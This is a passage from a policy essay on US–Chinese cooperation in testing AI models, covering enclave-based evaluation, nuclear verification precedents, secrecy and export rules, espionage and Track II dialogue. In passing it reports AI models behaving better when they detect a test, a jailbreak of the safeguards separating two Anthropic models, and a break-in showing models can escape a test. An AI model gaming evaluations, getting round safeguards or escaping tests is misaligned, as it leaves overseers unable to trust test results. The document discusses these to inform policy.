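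The two countries could use that software to test a few models that anyone can download, including some from each country. This would not measure the dangerous abilities of secret models, but it would show whether the test works. If laboratories in Beijing and Washington gave the same model the same questions and got scores ten points apart, they could share their records and look for the cause, as the network's members did with Llama.

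Once their results matched, each side could run the test at home on its own unreleased models and tell the other that it had done so, without giving a score. Nobody could check this claim before a model was released. After release, the other side could repeat the test and compare. A company that had lied would risk exposure, although it could blame the difference on later changes to the model.

A neutral host could provide an earlier check. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISSI, launched a programme in July 2026 that shows how this might work. Experts give NIST their private questions, and developers give it their models. NIST runs the tests and reports the scores without giving developers the questions. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public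 safety.

China would not send an unreleased model to an American agency, so the two countries would need a host elsewhere. Singapore is the obvious candidate. It has led joint testing exercises, maintains its own testing software and already brings Chinese and American scientists together. But it also belongs to a testing network that includes the United States and excludes China, which may make Beijing doubt its neutrality. Any host that held both countries' best models and most sensitive test questions would also be a target for spies.

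Secure computing could reduce the need to trust a host. Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. A test would work roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a program that will put the questions to the model, mark the answers and release only a score.
2. The processor produces a signed statement showing that it is running exactly that program.
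3. The developer sends the model in encrypted form, and the testers do the same with their questions.
4. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials which suggest that secure environments can keep test questions private. The trials do not show that rival governments would trust such an environment with a frontier model and test questions about weapons. The World Internet Conference plan lists similar techniques only as something to explore.

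One difficulty is trusting the hardware. American companies design most of the processors that could do this job for a large AI model, so Chinese participants would have to trust that the signed statement was true and that the chip had no backdoor. American participants would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Researchers can also compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, which requires less trust in the chip but is far too slow for today's largest models.

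The developer could also cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. The enclave can show which model it tested, but somebody would still have to confirm that the company's customers or researchers use the same one. If the score was too sensitive to share, the program could report only whether the model passed an agreed threshold.

I expect testers would be most frustrated by not being able to see what went wrong. In the network's first exercise, the teams corrected Singapore's score by reading each other's code and the model's answers. An enclave would have reported the uncorrected score of 89.9% and deleted the evidence needed to correct it. The partners could reduce this risk by practising on a public model with harmless questions until their results agreed, then sealing the test. They might still miss faults that appeared only with the secret model.

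### Measuring each other's bombs

American and Soviet scientists solved a similar problem in 1988. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, and the Reagan administration said it could not reliably check whether the Soviet Union was complying. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, first in Nevada in August and then at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September.

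The American team preferred to measure the explosion with a cable placed in a hole near the one that held the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The Soviet team used a similar method, and both countries also recorded the seismic waves. Equipment so close to a bomb could pick up electrical signals that gave clues to its design, so the two sides restricted what the visitors could record. With these limits, the visitors learned very little about the weapon beyond the size of the explosion.

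In June 1990 the two presidents signed a protocol that allowed both kinds of measurement, and the treaty came into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control. Relations between the two countries were also improving quickly, so the experiment was not the only cause, but it did give the negotiators methods that both sides had tried.

The closest equivalent for AI would be a pair of visits. A Chinese team would run an agreed, harmless test on an unreleased model at an American company, and an American team would do the same in China. The hosts would inspect the visitors' software beforehand and limit what they could take home. As in 1988, each side would take the same risk and see the method work on the other's territory.

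The scientists of 1988, however, had an easier task because they were measuring a single physical quantity, the size of an explosion, against a limit already set by treaty. The United States and China have no agreed limit on a model's dangerous abilities, and a model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results show much beyond the specific settings of a test. Some AI models also behave better when they detect a test, a problem the 1988 scientists did not face.

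## How secrecy rules and fear of espionage limit exchange

The scientists who measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 worked under an agreement between their governments. AI researchers who want to share information with colleagues in a rival country usually have no such agreement to protect them. They have to work out for themselves what they can legally say, and a serious mistake can end their careers or put them in prison.

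### American rules

Classification, the legal restriction of information to people whom a government has cleared, mattered little for commercial AI when companies ran their own tests and owned the results, but it matters more now that the US government helps with testing. Tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks take place in a Top Secret setting, and in May 2026 CAISI, the American testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that also allow classified tests. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. A company that takes part may learn that its model is dangerous but not be free to explain how the danger was discovered.

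President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up the classified cyber tests (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models", and agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

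The Next Web reported that officials finished the voluntary framework for these tests in August but would not publish it. Chris McGuire, who wants a much harder line on China, called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune (2026). A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* was more sympathetic, because the tests could give the government early knowledge of new cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a weaker reason to hide who takes part and on what terms.

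The non-profit group Protect Democracy asked a court to order the release of the text of a secret US framework for evaluating AI, along with its legal basis and the names of participants (*Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). In November it declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

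This secrecy complicates the official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent hopes to exchange good practice in testing models before release, but Chinese officials could reasonably ask what the American practice is. Until June they could read CAISI's reports. CAISI could also share its findings with outside researchers because it is a civilian agency. Analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* doubted that this would continue if the security agencies gained more control. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

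Export controls also cover unclassified information. The Commerce Department may require a licence to send certain technology to China, or to explain it to a Chinese citizen in California who is not a permanent resident. Lawyers call the conversation a deemed export because the law treats it as if the technology had left the country.

Two exemptions protect most academic work. Anyone may share published information, including talks at conferences open to the interested public. Researchers may also share the results of fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish, as long as they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons.

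Neither exemption fits a closed safety dialogue very well. Slides taken from a published paper can be shown anywhere. But if a company's engineer shows an unpublished result to 20 invited guests under the Chatham House rule, the result remains unpublished and probably does not count as fundamental research either. The engineer may not need a licence, since much AI know-how is not on the list of controlled technologies, but a lawyer would have to check.

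The Entity List makes exchange harder because Americans need a licence to give a listed organisation, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, almost anything the export regulations cover. This includes unpublished know-how that they could freely share with an unlisted Chinese university. Americans may still meet a listed organisation's staff and discuss published papers with them. But cautious conference organisers can easily go further than the law requires, as NeurIPS did in March 2026 when its handbook appeared to bar every sanctioned institution.

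American scientists with federal grants must disclose foreign appointments and funding, and a 2022 law bars members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. These rules do not forbid anyone to attend a dialogue, but several prosecutions under the China Initiative concerned incomplete paperwork rather than stolen secrets, so scientists have reason to worry about leaving something off a form.

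### Chinese rules

China's rules are broader and less precise. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. The revision also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. A researcher at a state laboratory may not know that a result is a state secret or a work secret until an official decides it is.

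Under China's counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, spying includes obtaining documents or data that bear on "national security and interests", even if they are not state secrets, and the law does not define those interests. If a foreign scientist asked a Chinese scientist which tests their laboratory runs on unreleased models, the question might be innocent, but the Chinese scientist would have to consider how it would look to a security officer.

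Chinese organisations also need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and separate rules protect personal information. In March 2024, regulators exempted academic cooperation data that contains no important data or personal information. The exemption should cover most test scores, but it may not cover records of real users' conversations, which researchers need to study whether models can tell a test from real use. China has a version of the deemed-export rule too. Its 2020 export control law applies to Chinese citizens who give controlled items to foreigners, even inside China.

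Travel restrictions are a further obstacle. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal China's progress in AI, or that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and China has not published such a rule. Chinese scientists have continued to join dialogues abroad, including the 2026 meeting in Singapore.

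### One talk under both systems

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa studies AI safety at a university in California. She and a former classmate, who now works at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, plan a joint talk for a closed workshop in Singapore. The talk would compare how American and Chinese models behave when they detect that they are being tested.

She can discuss her published paper with anyone. She would also like to add results from an American company's unreleased model, but the company would first have to check whether it could show them to a foreign national. It would probably ask her to keep some confidential. If she agreed, that part of her work would no longer count as fundamental research. Sending the draft slides to her classmate could then require a licence, because he works for a listed organisation. Her university may also ask who is paying for the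 trip.

Her classmate needs his institute's permission to travel and probably its approval of his slides. A reviewer there has to decide whether an unreleased Chinese model's scores are a state secret or a work secret. The reviewer gains nothing by approving the scores and could get into trouble if they turned out to be sensitive, so he will probably have to cut them from his slides. Any records of real users' conversations may have to stay in Beijing.

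The two researchers can still legally give a talk, but it will consist of published papers and tests on public models, which they could have posted online. They also won't be free to share everything they know when the audience asks questions.

### The June 2026 suspension

The rules can also change suddenly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

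Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by lawyers, calls this the first known use of US export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on security grounds. The lawyers warned that a company could break such a rule even if no foreign employee logged in to the model, because the company's internal software might automatically send a foreign employee's request to the model.

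According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government imposed the export controls after Amazon reported a jailbreak of the safeguards that separate Fable from the more dangerous Mythos. Anthropic replied that the technique had uncovered only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Anthropic had promised to deal with security risks proactively and to work with the government on standards for future models.

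In the public accounts, nobody accused Anthropic's foreign staff of wrongdoing. The directive singled them out because export law classifies people by nationality, even though an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. A joint safety project that depended on either model would have stopped for more than two weeks, and its foreign members could not have learned why. The law is also unsettled on whether export controls can govern access to an AI model, so anyone planning such a project has to allow for another directive.

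### How AI secrets have leaked

An employee committed one of the best-documented thefts of AI secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential material about Google's AI chips and data centres into a notes application on a work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. At the time, Ding was building a career in China's AI industry.

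The distillation cases rest on accusations, not a verdict. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the "malicious campaigns", according to The Straits Times. China rejects the whole charge. Distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself, but American developers' terms of service forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

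In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had run such campaigns, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. If that is right, a seminar could not pass on nearly as much information.

A government that wants a model's weights could also break into an AI company's systems, which would be more direct than going through academic exchanges. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) describes a Financial Times report that rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's security at about level three, or slightly below, on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Security at that level can withstand ordinary attackers but not a foreign state's spies.

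RAND warns that valuable algorithmic insights, such as a better way to train a model, can leak through conversations or a visible screen because people can remember them. A spy has to copy a great deal of data to steal a large model's weights, but can remember an idea like "think step by step."

Scientists have leaked secrets in conversations with foreign counterparts. In 1985 Peter Lee, a physicist at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, visited Beijing and told Chinese scientists, partly in a hotel room, about classified work on using lasers to simulate nuclear explosions. He pleaded guilty in 1997.

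No similar leak from an AI safety forum is publicly known. This is only mildly reassuring, because most of the forums are a few years old, they meet in private, and a participant who gave something away might never notice. Recruitment may be a more serious danger than a careless remark, since meetings introduce people who know secrets to people who may want them. But the known and alleged losses have mostly come through employees and customer accounts, and cancelling the dialogues would not have prevented any of them.

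### The cryptography findings

A government that fears leaks will tell its friends about a danger before it tells its rivals, even if the danger threatens everyone. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they matter as much to users in China as to users in the United States.

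The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The centre's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the affected algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

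The NSA had warned the public only the day before that AI companies had made discoveries affecting systems in use. On 6 December, *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026) summarised the companies' joint statement for Chinese readers of the business news service Yicai. The statement mentions no private warning to any government except the American one.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them gave criminals little they could use. The December findings do affect systems in use, and anyone who knew the methods might be able to exploit the weaknesses until everyone had switched to new cryptography, which can take years.

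The two companies and the NSA told everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, but they did not share their method. A Chinese bank can follow that advice as easily as an American one. But the companies vouched only for the standards of NIST, the American standards agency. China has been developing its own, and its officials have to find out for themselves whether those standards have the same weaknesses. They may also wonder whether the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, will use the discovery before everyone else has switched.

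AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they are right, a Chinese laboratory may soon find the same weaknesses, and it would probably tell Beijing first. Under rules in force since 2021, China already requires companies to report software flaws in their products to the government within two days and bars anyone from sharing an undisclosed flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker.

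Allies have to wait for other information too. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 when it was released. If even Britain's testers have to wait, China is unlikely to get early access through a safety dialogue.

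### The nuclear laboratories' exchange

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists once had an official exchange, which began in 1994 and linked the American laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia with Chinese institutes, including the one that designs China's warheads. The scientists kept to unclassified subjects, such as how to verify arms control agreements and how to guard and count nuclear material. In 1998, at an institute in Beijing, they demonstrated equipment for protecting nuclear material. Both governments had an interest in protecting it, since terrorists could use stolen plutonium against either country.

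In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by the Republican Christopher Cox, published a report accusing China of stealing design information about seven American warheads. The committee said China had gathered secrets partly through contact with the laboratories' scientists. That spring, Los Alamos had dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, whom investigators suspected of spying for China. American bombs also hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May, and Beijing suspended arms control talks. The laboratory exchange ended after these events.

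There was little public evidence that the exchange had leaked anything. Investigators dated the most serious alleged loss, information about the W-88 warhead, to before the exchange began. The intelligence agencies separately concluded that spying had probably sped up China's weapons programme, but they could not determine how much of China's progress came from spying and how much from conferences, publications, contact with foreign scientists or its own research. Prosecutors never charged Wen Ho Lee with passing secrets to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, then pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling information, and the judge apologised to him.

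The two countries resumed work on securing nuclear material in the following decade and opened a joint training centre in Beijing in 2016. By then they had lost several years of cooperation on a danger that both recognised. An AI dialogue could end the same way if a spy scandal broke out elsewhere in the industry, even if nobody at the dialogue had done anything wrong.

### Safeguards and their costs

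Besides choosing a safe agenda, organisers can brief participants on what they must not reveal and how a skilled questioner might draw it out, for example by making a slightly wrong claim that an expert will want to correct. Afterwards, organisers can debrief participants and record what people asked and whether anyone showed an unusual interest in a secret. RAND concludes that practical steps like these can substantially reduce the risk of losing algorithmic insights, and that frontier developers may already take many of the simpler ones.

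However, debriefing scientists can make their foreign counterparts trust them less. If an American scientist reports to an intelligence agency after each meeting, Chinese participants will reasonably regard that scientist as a source for the agency. Americans will think the same of Chinese participants who have to describe their meetings to the authorities. A university or company could instead debrief its own scientists and tell the government only about suspected approaches by spies. Some officials would consider that too little, and a state laboratory in China could hardly refuse a government request for more.

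Participants can also submit papers for clearance and present only what the reviewers have approved. This leaves a record of what they were allowed to say, which would protect them if someone later claimed that information had leaked at the meeting. But clearance can take weeks, and AI research moves so quickly that a paper may be out of date by then. Approved papers also don't help much with follow-up questions. Speakers could answer difficult ones in writing after they return home, though this would make the discussion less engaging.

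Rules about devices are easier to enforce. Travellers can bring a borrowed laptop that holds only the approved slides, and everyone can leave their phones outside the room. A spy who hacked the laptop would then find only those slides, and nobody could photograph a screen. But these rules also stop researchers from rerunning an experiment or looking at a model's answers together, which is how the international testing network found out why its scores differed.

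Another possibility is to include someone with a security clearance, such as a retired official, who knows which subjects are secret and can steer the conversation away from them. This could prevent accidental disclosures that a briefing would not, because an uncleared professor may not recognise a secret. But if the official changes the subject whenever someone mentions a particular kind of cyber-attack, attentive listeners will learn that it touches on a secret. The official could avoid this by reviewing the papers beforehand and not attending.

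These precautions also remind participants that they are under suspicion. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, mostly around the time the China Initiative ended. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 65% worried about collaborating with China. Worried scientists may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower. Still, these scientists can best explain each country's research to the other. If they stay away, the organisers lose participants who would notice when two delegations used the same word to mean different things.

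Governments could relieve some of this fear by putting permission in writing. The US Commerce Department already gives exporters advisory opinions on whether a transaction needs a licence. It could publish an opinion confirming that researchers may discuss a named set of safety tests with Chinese colleagues, and the Chinese government could issue a similar notice. But an official in each government would have to sign the document and take the blame if something leaked.

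## Whether unofficial dialogue changes what governments do

Officials will probably take that risk only if they expect the meetings to be useful. Organisers hope that ideas scientists work out in private will end up in policy, and participants often say that they have. Outsiders struggle to check these claims, because private meetings leave few public records and the people who know most about them have the most reason to claim success.

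### Routes from a meeting to a policy

Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* describes in detail how a dialogue might influence a government. Founders Pledge is a charity that has helped to fund several US–Chinese dialogues, including the one between Brookings and Tsinghua. It drew on historical studies and interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers, and does not claim to prove that dialogues work.

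Participants in unofficial dialogue can influence governments most directly by advising officials and telling them what they heard, which both sides expect. Before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the American team met Pentagon officials and arranged to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). One participant, a former senior official, described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer". These contacts show that participants have access to officials. To show influence, a historian would want a dated briefing note, a later decision that followed it, and some sign that officials had not already been leaning that way.

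Participants in a dialogue can also try out an idea before any government adopts it. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, says that governments have "total deniability" about what participants discuss. The best evidence that a dialogue influenced a government would be an unusual proposal that appeared first in the dialogue's papers and later in the government's position. Even that could mislead, because officials sometimes ask participants to suggest an idea for them, and the proposal would then have come from the government.

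Shared terms are a third way unofficial dialogue could influence governments. If a glossary helped official talks, its definitions should appear in the negotiators' drafts, or their notes should mention a misunderstanding it cleared up.

Finally, participants in unofficial dialogue may later take office. Henry Kissinger went to several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, and through that network he learned in 1967 that Moscow feared an American rapprochement with China. He became national security adviser in 1969 and helped bring that rapprochement about. But Founders Pledge concedes that he might well have had the idea anyway. It is much easier to document an appointment than to show that the official would have acted differently without the meetings.

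Chinese participants may be able to influence policy without first taking a government job. One purpose of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, is to advise the government. The Carnegie Endowment lists Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, among CnAISDA's leading figures. Both are also well connected abroad. However, Carnegie says CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government is unclear.

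### What Pugwash achieved

Admirers of the Pugwash conferences credit them with contributing to five arms control treaties, from the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The evidence is clearest for the test ban. American negotiators wanted inspectors to visit Soviet territory to check whether tremors were earthquakes or secret underground tests, but Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would spy. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for visits. In a letter that December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations.

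Two senior American officials later credited Pugwash with a breakthrough, but one of them, Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, had attended Pugwash and so was not an independent witness. The governments never used the boxes. They could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to them, so their treaty left underground tests legal. Public anger about radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban Missile Crisis also pushed the governments towards a deal. The scientists' idea reached the Soviet leader in three months, but it did not settle the dispute they had designed it for.

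The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences took longer. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, American scientists argued that such defences would lead both countries to build more missiles. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still arguing for them to President Johnson. The Soviet Union accepted limits five years later. Its scientists may have slowly persuaded their leaders, but the government had also found that its system around Moscow worked poorly and had reason to fear that the Americans would build a better one.

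Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who traced how ideas moved through Pugwash, thinks unofficial dialogue mattered. He found that Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the military balance, because their government kept those figures secret. He also argues that Soviet centralisation sometimes helped, because an idea could prevail over powerful opposition if the general secretary accepted it. Mikhail Gorbachev later acknowledged that Pugwash had influenced him, which is better evidence than a participant's memoir. China also has a Politburo and a powerful general secretary, but Founders Pledge treats whether the comparison holds as a major uncertainty.

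Other historians think that governments used scientists more than they listened to them. In *Redefining Science*, Paul Rubinson argues that the American government largely resisted antinuclear scientists. It welcomed technical work that served national security and dismissed moral objections as emotional and unscientific, so many scientists kept to technical arguments. The Soviet government used Pugwash too. Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders, admitted that Moscow had clearly sent a few participants to push the party line, though he thought most were genuine scientists. The two views are compatible if scientists had the most influence when a leader already wanted an agreement and needed a way to reach it.

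### The seismic stations of 1986

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near each other's nuclear test sites. By July, American seismologists were recording tremors at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The US government had not sent them. The Soviet Union had stopped testing the previous August and wanted the United States to stop too, but the Reagan administration said it could not reliably verify a ban.

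The project proved that Moscow would allow American instruments on its territory. It also helped seismologists estimate the size of Soviet nuclear explosions. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who arranged the project on the Soviet side, advised Gorbachev, so the scientists had unusually direct access to the Soviet leader. In August the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union limited its own tests in the same way. Congress dropped the measure in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik.

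The project helped Gorbachev regardless of what the instruments recorded, because it drew attention to his halt in testing. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. Reagan continued testing throughout. The official Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 also used seismometers. The scientists had wanted to end nuclear tests, and they helped the governments find better ways to check a limit on the size of tests.

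### Brookings and Tsinghua

The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is the most promising AI case to examine because it has run long enough to leave a record. It grew out of a session on AI at a forum that Tsinghua held in Beijing in July 2019. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recalls that Brookings approached Fu Ying there, and the first round followed in October. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds by June 2026. The teams have mostly met in third countries, and they met online during the pandemic.

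Several participants described the work in a public discussion, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). They published nothing for the first few years. In the early rounds, each side sent the other memos, including one on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thought the memos were among its most useful products. He argued that both countries have a reason to cut corners if each believes the other does not understand the dangers, and that the memos showed that the experts, at least, did understand them.

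Jacquelyn Schneider, a war-gaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios to get people away from their prepared positions. In one type, an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, and she made sure nobody could tell which country it belonged to. Other scenarios dealt with disinformation and nuclear weapons. The Chinese team wrote some of them, and each side's choice of scenario showed the other what it feared most. Later the organisers put Chinese and American experts on the same team.

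The glossary came out of a similar difficulty. The first six terms the teams discussed included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". Dong Ting, who joined through the terminology group in 2023, said the group was useful even when it could not agree, because the differences showed how each side thought about risk.

The participants' claims about results vary. Xiao said the dialogue had met its original aims of building understanding and opening a channel for communication, though tension between the governments had limited its progress. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, noted that Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed one of its points of agreement, human control of nuclear launch decisions. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for much of the work, went further, saying the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary".

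### Did it prepare the official talks?

Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva talks of May 2024, says that one reason the teams had worked discreetly was to help the two governments become confident enough to deal with each other directly. Two years later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the dialogue had helped to lay the groundwork for Geneva, but they gave no evidence. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop belonged to a different dialogue series and thought AI would probably not have reached the presidents' agenda in November 2023 without Track II talks. Several dialogues may have contributed, but neither claim comes from an official who decided the agenda.

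Accounts of the Geneva meeting suggest that it was poorly prepared. The Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. His judgement carries weight because it does not help the case for his own dialogue. The dialogue may still have helped to persuade the governments to meet, but it did not give them a common agenda.

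The case that unofficial dialogue influenced the nuclear statement is stronger. By April 2024 the two teams agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, said in June that this was "long-stated U.S. policy" and that China had rejected it in Geneva, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Chinese experts had therefore accepted the principle while their government was still refusing it, about seven months before Xi endorsed it in November.

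That order of events fits the idea that unofficial talks prepared Beijing to agree, but there are other explanations. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that China was already showing signs of interest in such a commitment, months before Brookings described the experts' agreement. The two governments also worked on nuclear command directly in 2024, according to Kimmel. The Americans already held the principle, so the dialogue could have made a difference mainly in Beijing. Confirming that it did would take a Chinese briefing paper or an official's account of why Xi agreed, and neither is public.

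Forrest's claim about the glossary is weaker. The presidents endorsed a short principle that needed few technical definitions, and the experts had agreed on that principle before they published the glossary in August 2024.

The other series had a more modest result. Its participants played out an incident in which one country's weapon killed another country's pilot because of a faulty algorithm. They concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the armed forces could show they had tested the weapon carefully. They then drafted guidelines for testing military AI and investigating accidents. The exercise changed what the participants worked on, but neither military has publicly adopted the guidelines.

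### Do scientists' recommendations reappear in policy?

Several official measures resemble what scientists or dialogue members had asked for. The table lists the closest matches, with a reason to doubt each.

| Proposal | Government action | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023: scientists ask governments to register the most capable models and monitor large data centres | October 2023: Biden orders companies to report their largest training runs and computing clusters | Officials had been drafting the order for months |
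| March 2024: scientists set red lines on self-copying, deception, weapons and cyber-attacks | February 2024: a Chinese standard mentions all four dangers | The standard came first |
| September 2024: scientists call for agreement on incident reporting | September 2024: China's first AI Safety Governance Framework supports tracking and sharing incidents | The two texts appeared in the same month |
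| February 2026: Brookings and Tsinghua discuss misuse by non-state actors | May 2026: Bessent announces plans for a protocol on the same subject | Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in April |
| April 2026: scientists ask for tests before release, with legal thresholds | June 2026: a US order sets up tests before release | The tests are voluntary, and Mythos had already prompted the idea |
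| May 2026: Xiao proposes a way to communicate about AI incidents | September 2026: the presidents agree to set up an incident channel | Bessent wanted one too |
| June 2026: Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua suggests extending human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems | November 2026: Bessent says the presidents agreed on human involvement in military decisions | It was an obvious next step, and there is no public text |

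The resemblance in the second row is easy to misread. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by Concordia AI, records that Premier Li Qiang spoke in Davos in January 2024 about red lines that AI must not cross. The Chinese standard followed in February, and the scientists did not meet in Beijing until March. The scientists may have borrowed the phrase from officials, or both groups may have taken it from earlier discussions among experts.

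Documents can also use similar wording but differ in substance. The same standard requires companies to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data and find that 96% comply with content rules, but it contains no concrete measures against deception or self-copying. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to how China defines safe AI. A new Chinese safety rule may therefore not be a response to anything the scientists said.

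The strongest match in the table is probably the discussion of non-state actors. Members of both delegations wrote Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, and Tsinghua CISS published a longer Chinese report in March 2026, two months before Bessent spoke. So officials in both countries could have read detailed work on the problem by people they knew. But Guest and Williams had recommended the same subject for unofficial talks in 2024 because both governments already cared about it. When participants choose subjects on which governments are likely to agree, their dialogue will often seem to have predicted or caused the agreement.

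China's official guidance now describes loss of control in much more detail than in 2024, as the scientists had hoped. But version 3.0 of the framework appeared in September 2026, when Chinese experts were already discussing the Hugging Face break-in, so officials could have learned from the break-in, rather than from a scientists' statement, that models can escape a test. As recently as July, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese regulators still cared mainly about information security and political content. Neither government has adopted the scientists' most demanding requests, such as spending a third of AI research budgets on safety.

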